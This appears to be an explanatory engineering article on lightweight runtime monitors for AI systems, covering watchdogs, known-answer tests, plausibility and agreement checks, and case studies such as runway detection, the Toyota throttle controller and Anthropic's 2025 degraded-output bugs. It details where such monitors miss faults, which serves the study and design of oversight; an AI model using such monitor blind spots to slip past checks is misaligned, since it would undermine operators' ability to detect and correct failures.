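# Lightweight runtime monitors for deployed AI systems: when they give real assurance of safety

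## What is a runtime monitor, and what would count as assurance from one?

A runtime monitor observes a system in operation and raises an alarm or intervenes when the system violates a stated condition. One of the simplest kinds is the watchdog, a timer that resets a computer or forces it into a safe state unless the computer signals it in time. Watchdogs suit machines that fail by freezing, but a neural network often fails by returning a wrong answer in the normal format at the normal time, which a watchdog would miss. Having a working monitor is therefore little assurance by itself, because it also matters which failures would trigger the monitor and what people conclude when it stays silent.

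### A detector that feeds the brakes

One example is a car with a forward-facing camera. Many times a second, a neural network called the detector receives the latest image and returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. A controller reads the list and applies the brakes if a box lies in the car's path. The car can fail dangerously by not braking for a person, or by braking hard when nobody is there and a lorry is close behind.

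A monitor on this detector can observe the time since the last list arrived, the brightness of the image, the boxes themselves, or the numbers inside the network. Its condition is a statement about the observed quantity that should hold while all is well, for instance that fresh lists keep arriving. The threshold makes the condition exact, for example by allowing at most 200 milliseconds between lists. Crossing the threshold produces the alarm, which is only a signal. The response is what the car then does, such as warning the driver, restarting the detector or stopping. Designers usually intend the response to bring the car to a safe state, in which the hazard is absent or tolerable. A car stopped at the kerb is in a safe state, but one stopped in the fast lane of a motorway may not be.

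A timer on the box lists is a liveness check. It shows that the detector is still running and responding, regardless of what the lists contain. A plausibility check tests whether the content of an input or output is physically or logically reasonable, without access to the right answer. For example, a detected pedestrian fails the check if they are four metres tall or cross the whole image between two frames.

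Monitors make two kinds of error. A missed failure is a dangerous failure for which the monitor raises no alarm, and a false alarm is an alarm raised when there is no dangerous failure. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) measured both using three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, which is closely similar to the car's detector. The network made an error on about 20 percent of 2,212 synthetic test images. The first monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach path. The second, an out-of-distribution detector, flagged images whose brightness and other simple statistics were unlike those of the training images. The third compared the network's internal values with values recorded when it had been right. Together, the monitors rejected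 about half of the images that the network got wrong, but they also rejected images that it got right, amounting to 31 percent of the test set.

The same experiments produced something close to a common-cause failure, in which one fault or error disables both the system and its monitor. When the researchers added heavy random noise to the images, the network got 82 percent of them wrong. The monitor on internal values caught only about 6 percent of those errors, compared with 20 percent of the errors on the original images. Dario and colleagues attribute this weakness to the monitor's close ties to the network, which mean that whatever disturbs the network also disturbs the monitor. Another reason is probably that the monitor examines values belonging to boxes the network has drawn, so it may have nothing to examine when the network misses a runway entirely. The monitor on image statistics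 does not depend on the network, and it rejected all the heavily noisy images, including the 18 percent that the network had handled correctly.

### What "it is working" can mean

Someone who says a monitor "is working" because it has raised no alarms could mean any of seven things. The table lists them roughly in order of how hard they are to check.

| Claim | Evidence for it in the detector | How it can hold while the next claim fails |
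|---|---|---|
| The system responds | A signal arrives from the detector's process | The box list arrives two seconds late |
| It responds on time | Every list meets its deadline | The network starts before the image correction step has finished |
| Its steps run in the right order | Each step leaves a mark, and the marks come in the expected sequence | A memory fault has altered the network's stored weights |
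| The computation is intact | Checksums over the weights and the image data match | An undamaged network draws a pedestrian four metres tall |
| The output is plausible | Boxes have possible sizes and move at possible speeds | The list is empty and a person is crossing the road |
| The output is correct | Boxes match the real objects | The controller brakes too late for a wet road |
| The resulting behaviour is safe | The car keeps clear of people and does not brake dangerously | |

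Evidence for the first four claims, such as a timer reading, a log of steps or a checksum, requires no information about the road. Checking plausibility requires general facts about bodies and speeds. Checking correctness requires knowing what is in front of the car in this frame, which is what the detector is there to find out. Conventional safety monitors avoid this problem by using a second source of observation, but Dario and colleagues note that for complex vision tasks there is no straightforward alternative to a neural network.

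One of these claims can fail while another holds, so each needs its own evidence. A detector with one corrupted weight may still draw the right boxes. A car may still behave safely when its detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, because the next frame arrives a moment later.

After a battery fire on a parked Japan Airlines Boeing 787 in 2013, investigators found that the flight data recorders had kept recording seemingly valid values after the source stopped supplying data, FlightGlobal reported. A check for a steady flow of readable numbers would have passed. The equivalent in the car is a camera that keeps resending its last image. The detector processes each copy promptly and without error, and the boxes look plausible, but they describe the street as it was ten seconds ago.

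The gap between plausible and correct is wider. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, drove three 2023 car models at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing a dark or dimly lit track. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that the Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84 percent of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88 percent. The Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one run, so the task was feasible. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, the Honda and Mazda did not slow at all in any lighting, and IIHS could not say why. The Mazda did cut its speed by 84 percent for a dummy in plain black clothes under the brightest lighting, so its braking system was evidently running and a liveness check would have found no fault. A plausibility check on the output would probably have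 passed too, since an empty road is a reasonable thing for a detector to report.

Newer cars are generally better at avoiding pedestrians at night. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that in tests by AAA, the American motoring association, cars avoided none of the night-time impacts with pedestrians in 2019 and 60 percent in 2025. High-visibility clothing still had effects ranging from improved avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

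### Assurance, and a test for it

A vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". The claim must be a true-or-false statement that some well-defined property stays within limits, with a limit on the uncertainty, for a stated period and under stated conditions. For a pedestrian detector, it could be something like "over the next year, in daylight and dry weather at up to 50 km/h, the detector reports at least 99.9 percent of pedestrians within 30 metres, each within 200 milliseconds" (the numbers are illustrative). "The detector is safe" is too vague to qualify. Engineers assemble such claims into a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard does not cover services in ongoing operation, so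 applying its definition to a monitor that runs for years goes beyond its scope, though the extension is natural.

A monitor provides grounds of this kind only if it would have behaved differently had the system been unsafe. Rae and Alexander (2017) observe in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* that regulatory approaches typically rest on the assumption that an activity which demonstrates safety would also have revealed danger.

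Bayes' rule turns the test into arithmetic:

odds of unsafe after silence = odds of unsafe before × P(silence if unsafe) ÷ P(silence if safe)

If the monitor is as likely to stay silent in the unsafe case as in the safe one, the ratio is 1 and its silence carries no information. The closer the ratio is to zero, the stronger the evidence of safety that silence provides. A watchdog timer has a low ratio when the danger is a frozen detector, but a ratio of 1 when the danger is a detector that misses a pedestrian in reflective strips, however reliable the timer is.

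The runway experiment shows how weak the evidence can be even from monitors designed for neural networks. Here, an error by the network counts as the unsafe case. The published figures imply that the monitor on internal values raised no alarm on 80 percent of the images the network got wrong and on 92 percent of those it got right, a ratio of 0.87. The absence of an alarm therefore lowers the chance of an error only from 20 percent to 18. Using all three monitors together hardly helps, since the network is still wrong on about 18 percent of the images that pass them all. Together the monitors catch half the errors, but they also reject 39 percent of the images the network got right.

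That comparison is a little harsh, because the monitor on the approach path is meant to reject images from outside that path, including those the network handles well, and Dario and colleagues deliberately chose a simple out-of-distribution detector to illustrate the principle. They still judge the resulting loss of availability too great for safety-critical use.

### Probative blindness

Rae and Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that produce confidence out of proportion to what they reveal about real problems. Their definition requires a specific activity at a particular time, an intention or belief that it provides new information about safety, and no resulting change in what the organisation believes. The last element is a problem because a sound inspection of a good product also leaves beliefs unchanged. A better way to tell a blind inspection from a sound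 one is to ask what it would have shown if the product had been bad.

One of their examples is the inspection of battery cells for the 787. In January 2013, lithium-ion batteries failed on two of these aircraft, one parked in Boston and the other in flight. The battery manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had used a CT scanner to check finished cells for bad welds and stray debris, and had rejected less than 1 percent of them. When investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) visited the factory, they found that the scanner's resolution was too low to show many internal features, including the individual layers of the cell's windings, so small debris and wrinkles in the windings might go unnoticed. GS Yuasa said it had not known that debris might be invisible on its scans. The investigators scanned 40 cells from five batteries themselves and found wrinkled windings.

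A rejection rate under 1 percent could mean that the factory makes few defects or that the scanner cannot show them. The NTSB acknowledged both possibilities and, having seen the production line, concluded that the inspection did not screen adequately. Rae and Alexander go further, writing that the scans could not show such defects at all. On either account, the low rate alone could not support the claim that the cells were sound. A year without alarms from the car's monitor is ambiguous in the same way.

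Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that lead to blindness, and the 787 programme shows all of them to some degree:

- Strong prior belief in safety. GS Yuasa had over 14,000 cells of similar design in service, and none had overheated uncontrollably, so it did few physical tests.
- A shift of purpose from safety to compliance. Most of the activities that the accident report found inadequate had complied with the rules.
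- Success that consists in finding no problems. The analysis existed to demonstrate that the design met numerical targets. It put the chance of a cell venting smoke below one in ten billion flight hours; both failures came within the first 52,000.
- A strong desire for certainty and closure. The US aviation regulator was worried enough to write nine special conditions for the batteries, then accepted fairly weak evidence that the design met them.
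- Too little capacity to do the work properly. Reviewers failed to challenge key assumptions, and the NTSB recommended better training for them.
- Separation of the safety work from design or operation. GS Yuasa had long experience of batteries and little of aircraft. It ran a crucial short-circuit test on a development unit, below the battery's maximum operating temperature of 70 °C.
- Difficulty in responding to bad news. A new problem would have undone a slow and expensive certification.

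Most of these could arise with a runtime monitor. A long record without alarms strengthens prior belief, a rule that requires a watchdog makes installing one the goal, and a team that has to keep false alarms down has a reason to loosen the threshold. Rae and Alexander treat the blindness as a property of particular activities, not of techniques, so it lies in how people use a monitor rather than in the device. They also separate work that makes a system safer from work that demonstrates its safety. A watchdog that restarts a frozen detector makes the system safer, so it is worth having even where its silence is almost no evidence of safety.

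The causal part of the theory is based on four accidents, which the researchers chose because the investigations were deep and the records open. They read the evidence in hindsight, had no comparison group of safety work that wasn't followed by an accident, and present their causes as cautious hypotheses. For ordinary operation, they propose looking instead at how often a safety activity leads to a significant change in the design or in how people run the system.

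## What does a watchdog prove about an AI system?

A watchdog stays silent as long as it receives the required signal. How much this proves depends on how much of the system must work to produce that signal. Engineers use four main designs, which differ in how easily a faulty computer can produce the signal by accident. Even the strictest design checks only the computer that runs a neural network, not the network's answers.

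### Four designs

The simplest design is a timer with its own clock. Suppose the car's detector must send a pulse to a separate chip after every box list. The chip counts down from 200 milliseconds, and each pulse restarts the count. If the count reaches zero, the chip resets the detector's computer. This catches a program that has crashed or got stuck, such as in an endless loop. The timer needs its own clock because a shared clock that stopped would stop the countdown too. Many processors have a built-in watchdog. *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits*, an article by the watchdog chip maker Analog Devices, warns designers not to rely on it alone, because a fault in the processor may disable the timer as well.

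A windowed timer also rejects pulses that come too early. If the window runs from 150 to 200 milliseconds, the chip will reset a program that skips the neural network and sends its pulse after 20 milliseconds. A simple timer would let that program run indefinitely. Analog Devices claims that a windowed timer guarantees that all the subroutines run on time. That is too strong, because a program that skips a 10-millisecond routine can still send its pulse within the window.

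Checking program order as well as timing catches most of what timing alone misses. Each routine writes its own marker into a list when it runs. After the last routine, the program compares the list with the expected sequence and sends the pulse only if they match. This catches missing or out-of-order steps, such as a network that runs before image correction, even when the total time is normal.

In a challenge-response design, the processor has to calculate the right reply before the watchdog will accept its signal. One Analog Devices chip holds an eight-digit binary number for the processor to read. The processor counts the 1s among the eighth, sixth, fifth and fourth digits from the right. It then drops the leftmost digit, shifts the rest one place left, and fills the gap with 1 if the count was odd or 0 if it was even. For 10110010, the right reply is 01100101. The numbers run through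 all 255 nonzero values in a scrambled order, so a processor that keeps repeating one reply soon fails. This design can therefore also detect a processor that still steps through its program but can no longer calculate properly.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, limits the diagnostic coverage a designer may claim for a watchdog, which is the share of a component's dangerous failures that the watchdog detects. Table A.10 in part 2 of the standard allows at most low coverage for a timer with its own clock, medium for a windowed timer, and high for timing combined with program order. The usual percentages for these grades are 60, 90 and 99, so a designer has to assume that the three designs miss at least 40, 10 and 1 of every 100 dangerous failures. The table has no separate entry for challenge-response watchdogs. Analog Devices writes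 that only deliberate fault insertion can validate the coverage claimed for a design outside the standard.

The percentages apply only to failures of the program sequence, in which the processor runs the wrong steps or runs them at the wrong time. An engineer could truthfully claim 99 percent coverage for a detector that misses every pedestrian wearing reflective strips. The percentages also don't measure how much of the car's total risk a watchdog removes.

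### Why a watchdog needs a deadline

All four designs check that something happens by a certain time. It might seem more natural to check that the detector eventually responds, without choosing an arbitrary number of milliseconds, but no monitor can do that. The computer scientists Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave the standard explanation in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that have it. They then define two kinds of property:

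- A safety property is one where every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair.
- A liveness property is one where every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies it.

"Each box list arrives within 200 milliseconds of the last" is a safety property. Once 201 milliseconds have passed without a list, the detector has broken the rule, and nothing it does later can undo that. "After each list, another eventually arrives" is a liveness property. Even if the detector has been silent for an hour, a list could still arrive in the next minute, so no finite observation can refute the claim. Watchdog designers therefore replace "eventually" with a number, which they have to justify from the hazard. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.8 metres in 200 milliseconds. A longer deadline lets it travel further with a failed detector, but a shorter one causes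 false alarms when a frame takes unusually long.

The terminology is confusing because what engineers call a liveness check tests what Alpern and Schneider call a safety property. They use "safety" for any property whose violations can always be detected from a finite observation, whether or not the property has anything to do with harm.

A watchdog cannot prove that a property will hold in the future, even if the property is refutable. If the watchdog has not triggered by noon, that shows only that the pulses met their deadlines until noon.

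Correctness can also be a safety property. For example, a single omission permanently violates the requirement that "no box list ever omits a pedestrian within 30 metres". A watchdog cannot detect that violation because it monitors only the timing of pulses, which carries no information about the road.

### The Toyota throttle controller

A watchdog can also fail to notice that software has stopped. The best-known alleged example is the throttle controller of the 2005 Toyota Camry. In September 2007, Jean Bookout lost control of her Camry on an exit ramp in Oklahoma. Her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died, and Bookout spent five months recovering. The plaintiffs argued that faulty software had held the throttle open. Toyota blamed driver error, and its lawyer suggested that Bookout had pumped the accelerator instead of the brake.

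Michael Barr, a software engineer and expert witness for the plaintiffs, had spent well over a year studying Toyota's source code. The main processor ran 24 tasks, small programs that take turns and should all stay active. Barr told the jury in his trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, that a single flipped bit in the operating system's memory could stop a task from running. The most important task, known at the trial as Task X, calculated how far to open the throttle, handled cruise control and contained most of the fail-safes.

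According to Barr, a hardware timer interrupted the processor at regular intervals to run a short routine that reset the watchdog. The interrupts would keep coming even if most of the tasks were dead. Philip Koopman, the plaintiffs' other software expert, describes the accepted alternative in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (2014). The software checks every task and resets the watchdog only if all of them are alive. He also points out that Toyota's design looked for an overloaded processor, whereas a dead task makes the load lighter. Even an overload could last up to 1.5 seconds before the watchdog reset the processor, according to EDN's *Toyotas killer firmware*, and a car at 100 km/h covers about 42 metres in that time.

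Barr's slides list what happened when each of 24 tasks died on its own, based on vehicle tests and the source code. The watchdog caught one death, that of a task that runs every millisecond. Other mechanisms caught eight, though four of these depended on the driver moving a pedal. The remaining 15 went undetected in at least one vehicle test. One in 24 is not the watchdog's diagnostic coverage, because some of the deaths would not be dangerous. Eight of the undetected deaths involve the spark on a single cylinder, and losing that would presumably make the engine run badly without making the car speed up.

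In October 2013, the jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million in compensation. Safety Research & Strategies (2013) reports that the jurors also found "reckless disregard", and that Toyota settled hours later, before the jury could set punitive damages. The plaintiffs' lawyer thought the verdict rested partly on the skid marks, one 150 feet long, which showed Bookout had been braking.

NASA engineers, by contrast, found no electronic cause of unintended acceleration when they studied Toyota's electronics in 2010 and 2011. The US Transportation Secretary, Ray LaHood, then announced that no such cause existed for high-speed cases. Koopman considers that claim an overstatement, because the NASA team had little time and incomplete information and did not clear the system. Barr made the same point in a statement carried by the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended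 Acceleration* (2013). He also testified that NASA wrongly believed the 2005 Camry's memory had hardware protection against flipped bits.

The theory that Task X died in Bookout's car also has serious problems. In a published critique, an engineer whose company has since worked for several carmakers objects that Barr showed neither evidence of memory corruption in that car nor a specific bug that would have caused it. Koopman estimates that dangerous hardware faults would occur about 31 times a year, per chip, across one model year's Camrys. If he is roughly right, such faults do happen somewhere in the fleet, but that is weak evidence that one happened in a particular car on a particular day.

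The critique's stronger objection concerns a fail-safe on a second processor. If Task X died and the driver then pressed or released the brake, this processor was meant to force the throttle to idle about 200 milliseconds later. By Barr's own account, Bookout had braked to leave the highway and the trouble began on the ramp. If the task died while her foot was on the accelerator, her next press on the brake should have triggered the fail-safe. If it died while she was braking, the throttle should already have closed, because Task X ran many times a second and would have registered her releasing the accelerator. Barr answered that the fail-safe was not fully reliable and that a second memory corruption could have changed the throttle setting. The critique found no evidence for either at the trial. Barr presented two tests of Task X's death, one involving cruise control and the other with both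 pedals pressed at once, and neither matches his account of the crash.

The cause of the crash is therefore still in doubt, and a civil verdict does not settle it, because it requires only that something be more likely than not. But these objections do not answer the criticism of the watchdog. If a timer interrupt sent the signal, the signal would have continued after Task X died, whether or not Task X ever died on a road. The evidence for this flaw comes from the plaintiffs' witnesses and from source code that few outsiders have seen. However, Barr told the jury that Toyota's expert had not rebutted his analysis of the watchdog, and some of the vehicle tests behind Barr's list of task deaths came from that expert.

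### Which AI faults stop the signal

The same mistake is easy to make with an AI system. A server often runs its neural network in one process and answers health checks from another, so the checks can keep succeeding after the network has stalled. The table assumes a better arrangement, in which the detector's own program sends the pulse at the end of each pass through the network.

| Fault in the detector | Timer with its own clock | Windowed timer | Timing and program order | Challenge-response |
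|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Detects | Detects | Detects | Detects |
| Deadlock, in which two tasks wait for each other forever | Only if the pulse depends on a blocked task | Only if the pulse depends on a blocked task | Detects if every task leaves a marker | Only if the reply depends on a blocked task |
| Frozen camera frame | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Corrupted weights | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
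| Confident misclassification | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |

The lower three rows look the same because a typical image network performs the same multiplications in the same order for every image. Its running time doesn't change when it misses a pedestrian or when its weights are damaged. In conventional software, a fault often does change the running time or the steps executed, because the software takes different paths through its code for different inputs. Challenge-response does not help with the network, because the processor can shift eight binary digits correctly without using the network's weights.

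Timing is a poor guide to a language model's answers for a different reason. Its replies vary in length from one word to many pages, so a watchdog has to allow a very wide range of total response times.

Designers can extend the watchdog to some of these faults by adding conditions for sending the pulse. The camera could number its frames, and the program could withhold the pulse when the number stops rising. It could also withhold the pulse when a checksum over the weights fails to match. The watchdog then reliably acts on the result of another check, and the fact that it hasn't triggered is only as informative as that check.

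### A service that degraded while it kept responding

In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs lowered the quality of answers from Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, but the models kept answering. The incident's entry on Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), describes degraded quality and mentions no outage. Anthropic later published a detailed account, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

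The first bug, introduced on 5 August, sent some requests to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's models at the time. A routine change to how the company spread its traffic then increased the share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. On Amazon's cloud service the share peaked at only 0.18 percent, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004 percent.

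On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers, and they occasionally gave a high probability to text that made no sense in context. Some people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The third bug was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions. It sometimes caused a routine meant to find the most probable next words quickly to return completely wrong results. Whether this happened depended on factors such as how many requests the server was processing together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic does not say what share of requests either bug affected.

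Besides checking that its servers responded, Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and releases changes to a small group first. It gives several reasons why these safeguards failed. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer could still score well. The evaluations were noisy, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. User complaints led to the investigation, though the early ones were hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback.

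Random variation in a benchmark score can hide a bug. Suppose a healthy model passes 80 percent of a benchmark's questions, and a bug makes it fail on 0.8 percent of requests, chosen at random. The pass rate drops to 79.4 percent. With 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 percentage points, which is enough to hide the drop. It would take about 16,000 questions to make the drop twice as large as the typical chance variation.

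Since then, Anthropic has developed evaluations that separate working from broken implementations more reliably, and planned to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. That test would probably catch a repeat of the stray Thai characters, but is unlikely to catch a fluent answer that is slightly worse than it should be.

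### Known-answer inputs

A known-answer input applies challenge-response to the model itself. The operator keeps a set of inputs with the right answers, feeds one to the running system from time to time, and compares the output with the stored answer. For the car's detector, this could be a picture of a street with a pedestrian at a known position. The processor has to load the weights and run the whole network to produce the right box, so the test can detect corrupted weights, which all four watchdog designs miss. The pictures should vary, or the system could pass by returning an old result.

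The operator also has to decide how close a match to require. If the hardware and software never change, the output may be identical each time, and the operator can require an exact match. But different chips can round numbers differently, and a tolerance wide enough to allow for that will also let through small amounts of damage. Language models also normally choose words partly at random. Switching the randomness off makes the answer easier to check, but the test may then bypass code that users' requests go through. Anthropic's compiler bug affected the word-selection stage.

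A known-answer input detects permanent faults more reliably than intermittent ones. If a fault affects a share *p* of requests and spoils every answer it touches, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The routing bug affected 0.8 percent of requests at first, so a single test would miss it 99.2 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance of detecting it would require about 370 tests at that rate, or 18 in the worst hour, when it affected 16 percent of requests. Both figures are lower bounds, because a model on the wrong server could still answer a test question correctly.

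They also assume each test has an independent chance of going to the wrong server. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so hundreds of tests within one conversation could all have gone to a healthy machine. To find the bug, the tests would have had to arrive as separate conversations, along the same routes as users' requests.

The system may still have faults even when every test passes. The test picture enters the detector after the camera, so the test can't detect a frozen camera. It may also miss damage to weights that barely affect the results for the chosen pictures. A fault that begins just after one test can go unnoticed until the next. If tests run every ten seconds, a car at 50 km/h can travel almost 140 metres in between.

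The largest gap is that the tests cover only the stored inputs, and the model will encounter many others. If the stored answers are the model's own earlier outputs, the tests check only that the model has not changed. Independent answers are better, but an operator looking for corruption will naturally choose pictures that the healthy model gets right, since a test that fails from the first day is useless as an alarm. If the model has never recognised pedestrians in reflective strips, the test set will contain no pictures of them, and the tests will keep passing.

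## How well do plausibility checks catch wrong outputs?

Unlike a stored test image, a live camera image does not come with the right answer. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note that operators therefore track substitutes, such as drift in the input data. A plausibility check also relies on a substitute, because it tests for something that usually accompanies a right answer: a value within normal limits, agreement with another sensor, steadiness from frame to frame, or an input that resembles the training data. It will therefore pass a wrong output that has the same property.

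### The landing monitors, one at a time

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors in their runway experiment and reported separate figures for each. The approach-path monitor accepts an image only if the aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a glide path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and within set limits on sideways position and attitude. The image-statistics monitor measures brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edge detail, and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are). It rejects an image if any of these falls in the extreme tails of the training data. To build the monitor on internal values, the researchers grouped the last-layer values from correct detections and drew a boundary around each group. The monitor rejects a detection whose values fall outside every boundary.

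The test images came from 79 runways that were not in the training data. The table shows the published results converted into shares of the images the network got wrong and of those it got right.

| Monitors in use | Wrong images rejected | Right images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Approach path | 23% | 20% |
| Image statistics | 20% | 19% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% |
| Approach path and image statistics | 37% | 34% |
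| Approach path and internal values | 37% | 25% |
| Image statistics and internal values | 35% | 25% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would reject equal shares of the images the network got wrong and those it got right. On ordinary images, the approach-path and image-statistics monitors did little better than that. The differences between their two rejection rates could be due to chance, because the network got only about 450 images wrong. Only the monitor on internal values rejected a clearly larger share of the images the network got wrong.

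The gains from the three monitors nearly add up when they work together. Dario and colleagues take this as a sign that the monitors complement each other, but the gains from unrelated monitors that rejected images at random would add up in much the same way. At the rates in the table, three such monitors would together reject about 51 percent of the wrong images, slightly more than the real ones did.

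Errors are hard to catch partly because of how they are defined. The network's box counts as wrong if the area it shares with the true runway is less than 70 percent of the total area the two cover. Some of the errors are probably boxes slightly out of place, which neither the image's brightness nor the aircraft's position would reveal.

### Limits on range and rate of change

For the car's detector, a range limit might reject any pedestrian taller than 2.5 metres, and a rate limit might reject any pedestrian moving faster than 45 km/h. Such rules work if real objects stay within the limits and faults tend to push values outside them. They miss any error that leaves size and speed within the limits, such as a pedestrian reported where the road is empty or a real one placed two metres too far to the left. They also accept an empty list of detections, because it contains no values to check.

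Tighter limits catch more faults, but they also reject true readings from unusual events, when people may need the readings most. This happened on American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, on 12 May 1997. The aircraft levelled off at 16,000 feet, and both pilots said the autothrottle was set to hold 210 knots. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), it was not engaged. The aircraft slowed to about 170 knots, the stall warning came on, and the aircraft rolled steeply left and right and fell more than 3,000 feet. One passenger was seriously injured.

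The computers behind the cockpit displays checked how fast readings changed, to keep false ones from the pilots. If the roll angle changed by more than 40 degrees per second, for example, a computer would reset and test itself for several seconds. But the flight data recorder confirmed that the aircraft had rolled that fast, so the check removed correct readings. The captain said the displays showed only a white diagonal slash for two to three seconds, which the first officer said happened "when the situation was at its gravest". During that time, the pilots had standby instruments for attitude, airspeed and altitude.

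The check did not cause the stall. The NTSB (1997) blamed the crew for letting the airspeed fall and for using poor recovery technique. Airbus said nobody had reported such a reset during an upset before, but the NTSB recommended a software change to prevent another one.

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) point out that the monitor on the flight responded to a high roll rate exactly as its designers had specified. The mistake was to treat a high roll rate as a sign of bad data. They conclude that there is little point in demanding a near-perfect monitor when the condition it checks is a poor indicator of the event that matters. The probability of imperfection, which they use to bound a system's failure rate, covers only how well the monitor implements its condition.

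How well a plausibility check catches wrong outputs depends on the situation. A roll-rate limit of 40 degrees per second may work well in normal flight, when an airliner has no reason to roll that fast, but it is useless during an upset. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that a better plausibility check was possible in that part of the aircraft. One alternative they suggest is to send a checksum with the data, which would test for corruption directly at any roll rate.

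The car's detector could have the same problem. A rule that objects cannot suddenly appear within ten metres of the car would remove many phantom detections, but it would also remove the detection of a child who runs out from behind a parked van.

### Agreement between independent sources

Agreement checks compare the output with evidence from another source, on the assumption that the two rarely make the same mistake at the same time. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of a model assertion, a short program that examines a model's inputs and outputs and flags likely errors. The example is for a car with a camera and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. For each object detected by lidar, the program looks for an overlapping box from the camera's detector and counts a failure if there is none. Written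 this way, the rule can catch an object that the camera's detector missed, but not a nonexistent object that only the camera's detector reported.

The researchers ran an agreement rule on recorded driving data, checked 50 randomly chosen alarms by hand, and found that a model's output was wrong in 49 of them. However, *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that a disagreement does not always reveal which sensor is at fault. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving system that rechecks disagreements that recur. It collects camera detections with too little lidar support and lidar clusters that match no camera detection. If a case recurs often enough within a short period, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, examines the relevant part of the image and replies "keep", "drop" or "uncertain".

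A more demanding version calculates what the other sensor should have measured. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) takes a vehicle's predicted position, size and heading, calculates the radar reflections such a vehicle should produce, and measures how much the real reflections differ from them. This can expose a vehicle predicted to be in the wrong place or facing the wrong way. But the calculation starts from a predicted vehicle, so it can't catch one that the network missed entirely.

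Errors shared by both sources pass all of these checks. If neither the camera nor the lidar picks up a pedestrian, their lists agree. A loose definition of agreement lets through more errors. In *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026), the camera image has to confirm an obstacle before the car brakes. Over 317 test cases, the check confirmed 99.4 percent of the real obstacles, but only 66 percent of the obstacles it confirmed were real. That share fell to 27 percent in the evening, because street lights and reflective surfaces added edges to the image that counted as confirmation. The share also depends on how many real obstacles each group of tests contained, so lighting may not explain the whole drop. A stricter threshold would have reduced the false confirmations, but the designers kept a loose one so that the car would miss fewer real obstacles.

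### Consistency over time

Detections often disappear for a tenth of a second while the real object is still there. A detector that treats each frame separately may lose a car for one frame because of blur, a change of light or a passing obstruction. *Albireo* (2026), a video detection system for small devices, corrects this "detector flicker" by keeping an established object on its list for up to two frames after it goes missing, provided that the last real detection had a confidence of at least 0.5.

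Kang and colleagues used the same idea to raise alarms. Their flicker rule flags an object that appears, disappears and reappears within a set time, and a related rule flags objects that appear only briefly. In video of a street at night, the detector was wrong in 48 of 50 flicker alarms and 44 of 50 alarms for brief appearances. They also wrote a rule for heart recordings. Medical guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal before a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, so the rule raised an alarm if the classifier switched to another diagnosis and back within 30 seconds. All 50 of the alarms they checked pointed to real errors.

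The alarms were usually right, but Kang and colleagues did not measure how many errors the rules missed. The video detector was also weak, scoring 34 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure. Alarms are more likely to be right when errors are common, so the same rules would probably produce a larger share of false alarms on a better detector.

All such rules assume that the scene changes slowly compared with the frame rate. Kang and colleagues could not use the flicker rule on their driving data, which had only two frames per second. The rules also fail to catch steady errors. A detector that misses a pedestrian in every frame produces no flicker, and a frozen camera produces consistent boxes. The flicker rule also accepts an established object that disappears for good, because it flags a disappearance only if the object returns.

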